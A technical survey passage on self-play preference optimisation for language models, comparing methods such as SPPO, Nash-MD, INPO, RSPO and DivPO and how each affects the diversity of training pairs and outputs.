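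According to a formula from Swamy and colleagues, each response's equilibrium share is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, while B beats C and C beats A only 60 per cent of the time, C's share is two-thirds and A and B have one-sixth each, so two draws from the equilibrium differ only half the time.

If response A beats both B and C, even with probability 0.51, the equilibrium always plays A, so every pair compares A with itself and variety disappears. Swamy and colleagues prove that when such a winner exists, their method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$, so variety can disappear quickly.

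Any variety is a by-product of this objective. If the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, both players would use each a third of the time at equilibrium, even if all three were near-identical sentences. If A, B and C were completely different essays and A beat each of the others 51 per cent of the time, both players would always use A. If the judge were indifferent among all three, every mixture would be an equilibrium, including those that always use the same essay.

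### What the KL penalty preserves

Most methods add a KL penalty, so that each player pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)/\beta}$$

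This is the formula for the best policy in ordinary RLHF, with the probability of winning in place of the reward model's score.

Suppose A beats B and C 70 per cent of the time, B and C are evenly matched, and the reference policy uses all three equally. A's chance of winning against any of the three is then 20 percentage points higher than B's or C's, so the equilibrium policy plays A $e^{0.2/\beta}$ times as often as it plays B or C. With $\beta = 1$, it plays A 38 per cent of the time, and two draws from it differ 66 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, those figures are 79 and 36 per cent. With $\beta = 0.01$, it almost always plays A. The remaining variety comes from the reference policy, so one that rarely wrote B or C would preserve very little.

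### SPO: every response competes with the others

Two groups independently chose the name Self-Play Preference Optimization. Swamy and colleagues abbreviate their version as SPO. For tasks with prompts, the current policy generates at least two responses to each prompt, and a preference model or other judge compares every pair. Each response's reward is its average result against the others. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the policy, which then generates the next batch. SPO keeps every response, so mediocre ones also contribute to the update.

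Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on simple choices and simulated robots, not language models. In one experiment, the pooled preferences of three groups of simulated raters formed a cycle over three options. After 50 million steps, SPO's average choices almost exactly matched the minimax winner for a range of group sizes. A method that repeatedly refitted a reward model ended up choosing one option nearly always, because a reward model gives each option a single score, and such scores cannot represent a cycle.

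The match was for choices averaged over the whole of training. An average can be varied even if the policy is not varied at any particular time. In its simplest form, SPO updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\; e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In the three-response circle, suppose the policy plays A half the time and B and C a quarter each. C then wins 55 per cent of the time, A 50 per cent and B 45 per cent, so C's share rises. As C becomes common, B starts to win more often, and then A. With a fixed learning rate, each of these updates moves the policy slightly further from the equal mixture, so it spirals outwards. Pairs from one round may mostly repeat a single response, while the collection from many rounds contains all three.

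An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot showed similar movement. The judge's preferences about the direction in which the robot finished were circular, so no direction beat all the others. The judge also preferred the robot to travel at least a certain distance from the start. As training went on, the robot's final position moved around in full circles. Some of the variety was therefore between stages of training, and someone who collected comparisons at only one stage could have missed it.

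On control tasks whose preferences followed a single reward, SPO learned as fast as the reward-model method or faster. When the experimenters randomly flipped some labels, SPO performed noticeably worse on some tasks. A reward model fitted to many comparisons averages out some labelling errors, while SPO uses each noisy result directly.

### SPPO: the best and worst of five

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the same exponential update for language models. Their version, SPPO, replaces reinforcement learning with a squared error:

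$$\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat P$ is the response's estimated chance of beating the current policy. Training raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less often. Each response therefore has its own target, whereas DPO's loss controls only the gap between two responses.

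In each round, the current policy generated five responses to each of about 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared the responses with one another. For each prompt, the researchers kept the responses with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, along with their estimated win rates, and used them to update the policy. They ran three rounds, each with different prompts.

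Drawing more responses makes a rare style more likely to appear. A style with a 10 per cent chance in each draw appears at least once in 19 per cent of pairs, 41 per cent of sets of five and 57 per cent of sets of eight. But a response enters the training data only if PairRM ranks it best or worst. A novel answer ranked in between is left out, while two answers in the same style can form a pair if their scores are far enough apart.

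"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" compares SPPO with iterated DPO and IPO, a method related to DPO that works with general preferences. All three started from Mistral 7B Instruct and used the same judge and selection rule. The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
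|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Iterated DPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Iterated IPO | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |

After the first round, in which all three methods trained on responses from the same starting model, their results were within about one point of each other. In later rounds, each method trained on its own policy's responses, and the gap widened to more than eight points. The loss therefore affected both learning within a round and the data for later rounds, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A separately released model trained with three rounds of DPO scored 26.4 per cent, so SPPO's lead also depends on how well the alternative is tuned. Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, SPPO raised the win rate from 22.9 to 38.8 per cent.

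PairRM ranked the methods differently, preferring SPPO's responses to IPO's after the first two rounds but IPO's after the third. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers. IPO's answers had grown to an average of 2,760 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO's. If the explanation is right, improving at the game shifted the pairs towards PairRM's length bias, which GPT-4 Turbo's judgements did not show once AlpacaEval had corrected for length.

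The researchers also estimated win rates from two responses instead of five, and the final score was almost unchanged, at 28.3 per cent. This shows that a rougher estimate of the selected responses' win rates was enough. They still drew five responses and kept the best and worst, so the result does not show that two draws would produce equally useful pairs.

### Nash-MD: a mixture as the opponent

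Munos and colleagues changed where the second response comes from. In their method, Nash-MD, the current policy $\pi_t$ supplies one response and a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies supplies the other:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary self-play, while $\alpha = 1$ means the opponent is always the reference policy. The name refers to mirror descent, a family of update rules that includes the exponential one above.

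Calculating the mixture over whole responses is impractical because there are too many of them, so the program generates the second response one token at a time. At each step, it takes a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities for every possible next token and samples from the result. This only approximates the mixture in the formula, and the paper leaves the size of the difference open.

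A preference model then estimates the chance that the first response beats the second. The update raises or lowers the probability of the first response according to this estimate and the KL penalty. The second response affects training only through this comparison.

For an illustration of how the mixture changes the pairs, suppose that the current policy writes a padded 600-word answer 99 per cent of the time and a 60-word answer otherwise, while the reference policy has the opposite habits. Treating each length as a single response gives these results:

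| $\alpha$ | How often the opponent writes 600 words | Pairs with one long and one short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2% |
| 0.125 | 97% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 91% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 98% |

The mixture supplies comparisons that self-play rarely makes, but only a few when $\alpha$ is small. It also cannot restore a response whose probability has fallen to zero under the current policy, since multiplying by zero gives zero. An arithmetic mixture could, because it would sometimes draw the whole response from the reference policy.

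In the summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on 92,820 human comparisons, then used it to train policies with different values of $\alpha$. PaLM 2 Large, a bigger language model, compared the policies' summaries.

The policy with $\alpha = 0.125$ beat ordinary self-play 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.4 per cent for $\alpha = 0.25$ and 54.5 per cent for $\alpha = 0.375$. The researchers conclude that a moderate mixture works best, but this uneven pattern gives only modest support for the claim, and they did not tune each method separately.

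The evidence against always using the reference policy as the opponent is stronger. The policy trained this way beat the self-play policy only 21.1 per cent of the time. It also beat the reference policy less often than the self-play policy did (94.3 against 98.3 per cent). On this task, training against an improving opponent produced a better policy than training against a fixed one, even though the fixed opponent would give the most contrasting pairs in the example above.

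### INPO: the best and worst of eight

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, return to ordinary self-play. The algorithm in their theory, INPO, draws both responses from the current policy and needs only a label for the winner, not an estimated win rate. It then minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{m_t(y_w \mid x)}{m_t(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2, \qquad m_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}$$

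The mixture $m_t$ has the same form as Nash-MD's opponent, but INPO uses it only in the loss and never draws responses from it. For every pair, the loss trains the policy to increase the log-odds of the winner against the loser by $\eta/2$ relative to the mixture. Responses that win more often receive more upward updates, and over many random pairs these add up to the update that exact win rates would give.

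In the experiments, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a judge picked the best and worst through a tournament. The judge first compared the responses in four pairs, then compared the winners with one another to find the best and the losers with one another to find the worst. Including a final comparison between the best and worst, this took 11 comparisons per prompt, rather than the 28 needed to compare every pair.

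Zhang and colleagues describe direct sampling from the current policy as crucial to the proof that their loss gives the correct update. Selecting the best and worst of eight responses departs from that sampling. The resulting pairs differ more in quality than random ones, and the proof no longer guarantees that their labels lead to the game's equilibrium.

The researchers also discarded every pair in which the worst response beat the best one in the final comparison. Apart from ties, this can happen only if the judge's choices are circular, because the best response has already beaten the worst one in the tournament, either directly or through a chain of wins. The filter therefore removes this evidence of circular preferences, although representing such preferences is one of the main reasons to use the game.

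The main experiment ran three rounds of training, starting from a Llama 3 8B model that had not yet been through RLHF. With a preference model as the judge, INPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 42.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 32.8 for SPPO, 28.5 for iterated DPO and 16.0 for the starting model. On Arena-Hard, INPO scored 37.8 per cent, SPPO 29.2, iterated DPO 29.6 and the starting model 10.2. SPPO's 32.8 per cent on AlpacaEval is not comparable with the 38.8 per cent that Wu and colleagues reported, because they started from a different version of Llama 3 and used a different judge.

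Replacing the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model lowered INPO's AlpacaEval result to 37.6 per cent, still nine points above iterated DPO with the same reward model. Much of INPO's advantage therefore did not depend on representing circular preferences. Removing the KL penalty lowered INPO's score by only about one point on each benchmark, although the penalty gives the game its unique equilibrium.

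This table compares the four methods as sources of preference data. It describes the procedures used in the language-model experiments, except for SPO, where it describes the procedure proposed for tasks with prompts.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Source | What the judge provides | What updates the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | At least 2 | Current policy | Results for every pair | All responses and their average results |
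| SPPO | 5 | Current policy | Estimated win rates | Best and worst responses with their win rates |
| Nash-MD | 2 | Current policy and mixture | Probability that the first response wins | First response |
| INPO | 8 | Current policy | Winners of 11 comparisons | Best and worst responses as a labelled pair |

SPPO and INPO keep the pairs with the greatest difference in quality, and Nash-MD restores some of the reference policy's behavior. The main results of the language-model experiments are win rates and benchmark scores, which do not show whether any of these methods produced more varied pairs. Direct Nash Optimization, another 2024 method, added responses from GPT-4, so its data did not come from self-play alone.

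### Does better convergence change the data?

The guarantees for SPO and SPPO apply to the average of all the policies from training. Using that average as a language model would mean storing every version and choosing one at random for each answer. Researchers therefore want the latest policy to converge by itself. It provably does so under both Nash-MD and INPO in the game with a KL penalty, and its KL distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The pull towards the reference policy damps the spiralling that occurs without a penalty.

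Later methods use several techniques to converge faster or to reach the equilibrium of the original game. Optimistic methods, such as ONPO (2025), use the previous round's learning signal to predict the next one, which makes them less likely to overshoot. "Optimistic" here refers to a prediction about the opponent, not to optimism in exploration.

Nash Mirror Prox, also from 2025, is one of a family of proximal methods that take a trial step first. It provisionally updates the current policy, then returns to the starting point and updates again, using the provisional policy as the opponent. This changes the data slightly because some comparisons involve a policy that is one step ahead. But the provisional policy is close to the current one, so its responses are likely to be similar.

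Magnetic Preference Optimization and COMAL, both from 2024, change the reference policy during training. Magnetic Preference Optimization pulls the policy towards a reference policy, called the magnet, and periodically replaces the magnet with the current policy. COMAL solves the game with a KL penalty, makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. This is a version of the proximal-point method, which replaces one difficult problem with a series of easier ones. Both methods are meant to reach the equilibrium of the original game, which a KL penalty with a fixed reference policy would shift towards the starting model.

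These changes can either increase or reduce variety. In the three-response circle, a policy that converges to the equal mixture would produce different responses in two-thirds of the pairs in every round, instead of favouring one response after another. In the example where A beats both rivals 70 per cent of the time, one solution with $\beta = 0.1$ plays A 79 per cent of the time. If each solution becomes the reference policy for the next, each new solution multiplies A's odds against each rival by another $e^2$, or about 7.4. After five solutions, the policy plays A 99.99 per cent of the time, so approaching the equilibrium more closely leaves almost no pairs of different responses to compare.

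Convergence theory also describes far longer training than the language-model experiments used. SPPO and INPO each ran for three rounds, and over so few rounds the starting model, the number of samples and the selection rule may matter more than the eventual rate of convergence. A shared-objective method meant to produce variety needs something besides faster convergence, such as a regulariser that rewards variety or a larger population of opponents.

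## Why do self-play responses grow alike, and what keeps them apart?

Preference training makes winning responses more likely, which narrows the range of responses the policy produces. In self-play, the policy also generates the next round's pairs, so the training data narrow with it. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason online training is more prone to collapse than training on fixed pairs. In one experiment, models had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. Further training with DPO reduced variety even more, especially when the pairs came from the changing policy.

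### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how far this concentration can go. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and these are the only two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between their scores is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting that gap into the formula for the best RLHF policy gives

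$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer response $y$ to $y'$, and the reference policy writes both equally often. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes $y$ four times as often as $y'$, which matches the raters' preferences. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes $y$ $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as often. DPO has the same optimum. According to Slocum and colleagues, $\beta$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

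If raters were split exactly evenly between two responses, the policy would produce both equally often, but training amplifies even a slight majority. A 51–49 split among raters becomes 60–40 in the policy with $\beta = 0.1$ and 98–2 with $\beta = 0.01$. The policy could therefore almost stop using one of two synonyms that raters like about equally.

The preference game concentrates probability less than score maximization does at the same $\beta$, because its payoff is a win rate. In the 80–20 example with $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium policy produces $y$ about 95 per cent of the time.

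Data collection depends on how often two draws differ. A policy that writes both responses equally often produces a mixed pair half the time. If it writes one of them 95 per cent of the time, 9 per cent of pairs are mixed, and at 99.9999 per cent only about one pair in 500,000 is. The other pairs compare $y$ with itself or, in a real language model, with a close paraphrase. The two responses then have almost the same features, so a label adds almost nothing to the log-determinant, however evenly matched they are. If the judge must choose a winner, the label may record only noise or a quirk of the judge.

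Repeated rounds make this worse if each round's solution becomes the next round's reference policy, as in COMAL. Even with $\beta = 1$, an RLHF policy that starts at 50–50 would write $y$ 99.6 per cent of the time after four such rounds, if each round reached its optimum.

### Soft Preference Learning: a separate weight for variety

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but simply removing the penalty would not help. Without it, a policy can maximise its reward by always giving the highest-scoring response. The difficulty is that one coefficient controls two different things:

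$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is high when the policy generates responses that are unlikely under the reference policy, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. Raising $\beta$ therefore increases variety, but it also keeps the policy closer to a model that has not yet been trained on the preferences.

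Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, $\alpha$, and leaves $\beta$ to control the cross-entropy. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

The table applies this to the 80–20 example with $\beta = 0.1$.

| $\alpha$ | How often the policy writes $y$ | Exponent on the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.9999% | 1 |
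| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.1 |

The last column shows the drawback of the extra variety. Suppose the reference policy writes a piece of gibberish a million times less often than a sensible answer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that factor stays at a million. With $\alpha = 1$, it shrinks to about 4, and only a low score from the reward model can keep the gibberish rare. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1, because quality fell at higher values. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason, since exaggerating the majority view also averages out raters' random errors.

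Mistral 7B Instruct was trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, a fixed collection of human comparisons, then prompted for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. It kept giving the doctor the same name. Sampling at a temperature of 1.4 produced more variety but also many non-words. Training with Soft Preference Learning instead, with $\alpha$ set to twice $\beta$, increased variety with much less damage to the text. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution over each token separately, which can change which whole responses are most likely. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole responses and keeps their order of likelihood the same.

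These measurements describe the trained model's outputs. The training pairs came from an existing dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would affect pairs in self-play.

### RSPO: a pull back to the reference policy

SPPO limits how far the policy moves in each round but has no explicit penalty for drifting away from the original model over many rounds. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, add one to its loss:

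$$L_{\mathrm{RSPO}} = L_{\mathrm{SPPO}} + \lambda R(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$R$ can be any of several measures of the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Nash-MD also pulls the policy towards the reference policy, but its sampling procedure works only with the usual KL penalty. RSPO, like SPPO, samples from the current policy alone, so changing the penalty changes only one term in the loss.

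The usual KL penalty, also called reverse KL, is large when the policy produces responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Forward KL swaps the two policies, so it is large when the policy has stopped producing responses that the reference policy still produces. Chi-squared divergence penalises large differences between the two policies' probabilities more heavily.

Tang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct for three rounds with PairRM as the judge. After each round, they generated 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt and calculated self-BLEU on the first 200 tokens. A lower self-BLEU means the responses overlap less in wording. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

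| Penalty | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.758 | 28.5% |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 35.4% |
| Reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.691 | 34.2% |
| Chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.740 | 0.739 | 30.0% |

All three penalties in the table produced more varied wording and higher win rates than SPPO. The researchers also ran SPPO for nine rounds, but its win rate peaked at 29.2 per cent in the third, so more training did not close the gap. The gains on other models ranged from 1.3 points for Gemma 2B to 4.9 for Llama 3 8B.

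Forward KL was the exception. Tang and colleagues report that it did not improve diversity on its own, though they give separate self-BLEU scores only for its combination with reverse KL. This is surprising because forward KL is the measure that directly penalises abandoning a style. They attribute the result to how they estimated forward KL. They sampled responses from the current policy, gave more weight to those the reference policy would write more often, and capped extreme weights to keep training stable. Responses that the policy has nearly abandoned get the largest weights, so the cap weakens the penalty where it matters most.

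The success of reverse KL is consistent with the claim that the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity, because the two studies make different comparisons. Tang and colleagues compare a KL penalty with none, while Slocum and colleagues compare it with a penalty that weights entropy separately. Reverse KL can preserve several styles if the reference policy already produces them.

In SPPO, self-BLEU rose by only 0.007 between the first and third rounds, which suggests that collapse is slower in practice than in the two-response calculation. But three rounds is a short run, and self-BLEU can miss ideas repeated in different words.

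These self-BLEU scores measure how similar the policy's outputs are to each other. They are indirect evidence about the training pairs, because the policy at the end of one round generates the responses for the next. But PairRM keeps only the best and worst of every five responses, and the scores don't measure how much those two differ.

### S-SPPO: a weaker label for similar responses

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, examine the labels that near-duplicates receive. They used an embedding model to measure how similar in meaning the two responses in each pair of SPPO's data were, then plotted that similarity against PairRM's preference. PairRM often gave one response a large advantage even when the similarity was above 0.9, although the preference should be close to 50 per cent when two responses mean the same thing. The pattern held for three embedding models.

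S-SPPO moves these labels towards a tie. If $\hat P$ is a response's estimated win rate and $S$ is its similarity to the other response in the pair, with negative values set to zero, the new target is

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big)$$

The correction reduces a win rate of 0.9 to 0.7 if the responses' similarity is 0.5, and to 0.52 if it is 0.95. This matters because SPPO multiplies the win rate's distance from one half by a large number, 1,000 in these experiments, to set the target increase in the winning response's log-probability. At a similarity of 0.95, the correction lowers that target from 400 to 20.

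Weak labels could give the policy little training signal for distinguishing responses, so S-SPPO adds a second loss term that measures the similarity between the policy's own final internal vectors for the two responses. Minimising this term pushes the vectors apart. Performance was best when the term's weight was between about 0.1 and 1. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger weights push related responses unnaturally far apart.

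With Llama 3 8B Instruct, S-SPPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from SPPO's 38.8 per cent to 41.0 per cent. A newer version of the automatic judge gave higher scores to both methods, and Chen and colleagues used it to test the two changes separately:

| Labels moved towards a tie | Vectors pushed apart | Win rate after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 44.8% |
| Yes | No | 46.2% |
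| No | Yes | 45.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 47.5% |

The correction to the labels helped more than the separation of the vectors, which added only 0.4 points on its own.

The evidence that SPPO becomes unstable without these changes is weaker. On Arena-Hard, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. Chen and colleagues call this decline a severe collapse, but SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose in every round, and its MT-Bench score fell by only 0.08 on a ten-point scale.

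The correction also depends on what the embedding model treats as similar. A good 60-word answer and a padded 600-word version may have nearly the same meaning, so S-SPPO could turn a clear and useful preference for the short one into a near-tie. The same could happen to two mathematical solutions that differ by a minus sign. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mathematical case and point out that the correction can weaken a label but never reverse it. S-SPPO scored slightly higher than SPPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 78.9 per cent against 78.2.

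They also prove that the corrected game still has payoffs that sum to one, because the similarity is the same in both directions. SPPO is therefore still guaranteed to converge, but to the equilibrium of the corrected game, which may differ from that of the original.

Chen and colleagues say that S-SPPO preserves diversity, but they report no diversity score for the pairs or the final outputs. They do plot the similarity within each training pair, which is more relevant to this question than what most of this research measures. But they use it to diagnose bad labels, not to show that S-SPPO produces more varied pairs. Pushing internal vectors apart is not direct evidence of variety either, since two vectors can separate while the text stays the same.

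### Several opponents instead of one

A policy that trains only against its latest version may keep shifting its responses to beat whatever that version produces. Suppose the last three checkpoints (saved versions of the model) wrote almost only A, B and C respectively, the responses in the three-response circle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Against the latest checkpoint, which writes almost only C, B wins 70 per cent of the time, so training against that checkpoint alone moves the policy towards B. Against an equal mix of all three checkpoints, every response wins half the time, so training favours none of them.

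Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, turn this idea into a game with $n$ players. In the basic version of their method, MNPO, the players share one judge, and each update starts from the geometric average of the opponents' policies:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y \mid x) \propto \Big(\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^{(t)}(y \mid x)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} P\big(y \succ \pi_j^{(t)} \mid x\big)\Big)$$

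The exponential factor favours responses with a high average win rate. In one version of the method, the opponents are weighted combinations of past policies. In another, which lacks the theoretical guarantees, they represent different sources of preferences.

Past opponents can help preserve a style that the current policy has nearly dropped. If one opponent uses the style 40 per cent of the time and another 0.4 per cent, their geometric average is 4 per cent before rescaling. That is ten times the lower figure but well below the ordinary average of about 20 per cent, so one opponent that has nearly dropped a style sharply reduces its share. A larger population does not preserve variety when one response beats all the others, because that response wins against every opponent.

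Adding opponents does not necessarily make the pairs more varied. MNPO's practical loss, like INPO's, is designed for pairs drawn from the current policy, so the opponents affect the update but not the responses being compared. The paper claims better results than two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks and with varied annotators. These claims concern the final model's quality, not the diversity of its outputs or training pairs.

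Team-based self-play varies the pairs by drawing rejected responses from different stages of training. TPAW, the method in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), takes responses from the last three checkpoints and pairs each one with the answer to the same prompt in an instruction dataset. The dataset's answer always counts as the better one, so TPAW uses no judge, and the preferred response for a given prompt stays the same.

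TPAW also addresses the similarity between the two responses in a pair, which grows as the policy learns to imitate the dataset. When the responses are hard to tell apart, DPO-style training can make both less likely. If the policy becomes less likely than a past checkpoint to write the dataset's answer, TPAW multiplies that answer's score in the loss by six. It also gives more weight to comparisons with the checkpoint that currently separates the two responses least well.

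On GSM8K, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 56.9 per cent after four rounds of TPAW and 55.7 per cent without the team. SPIN, an earlier method that uses only the latest checkpoint as the opponent, reached 54.6 per cent. The gain from the team is about the size of the standard error that the researchers report for a similar GSM8K evaluation, so it could be due to chance. On a harder set of six benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 20.8 with TPAW and 19.6 with SPIN.

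Using two or four checkpoints gave worse results on GSM8K than using three. The paper suggests that adding checkpoints can improve diversity but also brings in weaker responses from early in training. It does not measure the diversity of the pairs or the outputs, so this explanation is untested.

### DivPO: rare good responses against common bad ones

The SPPO and INPO experiments keep only the best and worst responses to each prompt, which repeatedly rewards whatever kind of response the judge ranks highest. Wu and colleagues note that SPPO could instead keep every response. Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, still keeps two responses but chooses them differently.

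DivPO first draws a pool of responses and scores them with a reward model. Responses near the top of the score range form one group, and those near the bottom form another. It takes the most unusual response from the top group as the preferred one and the most typical response from the bottom group as the rejected one. It then trains on the pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

In this hypothetical pool, each group covers the nearest 20 per cent of the range of scores.

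| Response style | Score | How often the policy writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30% |
| B | 9 | 2% |
| C | 5 | 42% |
| D | 1 | 25% |
| E | 0 | 1% |

Choosing the best and worst responses would pair A with E, making an already common style more common and discouraging one that the policy rarely uses. DivPO pairs B with D, which promotes a good style that the policy rarely uses and discourages a bad one that it uses often. The label still agrees with the scores, because B is better than D. If the groups covered 0 per cent of the range, DivPO would choose the same pair as ordinary DPO. At 50 per cent, every response would be in one group or the other.

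Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual a response was in several ways, including its probability under the model, the frequency of its words and judgments by another language model. When the task was to invent a person, every correctly formatted answer received the same score, so most preferences reflected only rarity. A name could win only because the model seldom used it. To prevent a loss of quality, the researchers also included some pairs with one correctly formatted answer and one incorrectly formatted answer.

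They then generated 10,000 people with each model and calculated the number of distinct names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid answers. Averaged over the three attributes, online DivPO's outputs were up to 45.6 per cent more diverse than online DPO's and up to 30.1 per cent more diverse than the starting model's. Online training had made the collapse worse under DPO, but it gave DivPO better results than training on fixed pairs. On a story-writing task, DivPO increased diversity by 74.6 per cent with win rates similar to those of the standard methods.

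DivPO chooses its pairs for variety, but these results measure only the variety of the final outputs. Rarity within a pool also doesn't guarantee that two responses differ in an informative way. Because a reward model has already scored every response, training on the pairs leads the policy to use neglected styles but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) applies a similar idea before labelling. Its method, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization*, selects a few good but different responses, such as two, for a judge to compare. The labels therefore go to contrasting responses instead of near-duplicates. If the judge is a person, the labels can also reveal errors in a reward model.

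*DIVE* (2025) offers more direct evidence that the choice of pairs matters. In its preliminary experiments, the diversity of the examples selected for preference training significantly affected the diversity of the trained model's outputs, while the diversity of the whole pool mattered less. Its method removes extreme outliers, then adds responses one at a time to make the selected set as diverse as possible. This suggests that a penalty such as RSPO's could make the pool more diverse but have little effect on later outputs if the selection rule kept choosing the same kinds of response.

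## What does a second player trained to explore contribute?

Penalties and selection rules work on responses that a policy already produces. They can keep a neglected style in use, but they don't estimate which comparison would give the reward model the most information. Researchers can train a second policy for that purpose, using a loss that doesn't depend on winning.

### The main agent and the enhancer

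In Xiong and colleagues' scheme, the main agent maximises the estimated reward minus the KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF. In each round of online RLHF, this agent writes one response to every prompt and the enhancer writes the other. The algorithm then recomputes both policies from all the comparisons so far.

As in the log-determinant measure, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let $\phi(x,\pi)$ be the average features of a policy's responses to a prompt. Let $V_t$ be the matrix of feature differences from earlier comparisons, averaged within each round, with a small constant added to its diagonal. The uncertainty of a candidate enhancer $\pi'$ relative to the main agent $\pi_t$ is

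$$\Gamma_t(\pi') = c\;\mathbb{E}_x\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1} z}, \qquad z = \phi(x,\pi') - \phi(x,\pi_t)$$

The constant $c$ reflects how far the estimated weights could be from the true ones. The enhancer is the policy with the largest $\Gamma_t$ among those that satisfy

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \Gamma_t(\pi')$$

Xiong and colleagues explain this condition as a requirement that the information gained be worth the cost of moving away from the main agent. Their proof also gives it a more precise meaning. If $J$ is a policy's true average reward minus its KL penalty, then with high probability

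$$J(\pi') - J(\pi_t) \le \Gamma_t(\pi') - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

If a candidate fails the condition, the right-hand side is negative, so the candidate must be worse than the main agent. The condition therefore never removes the best policy.

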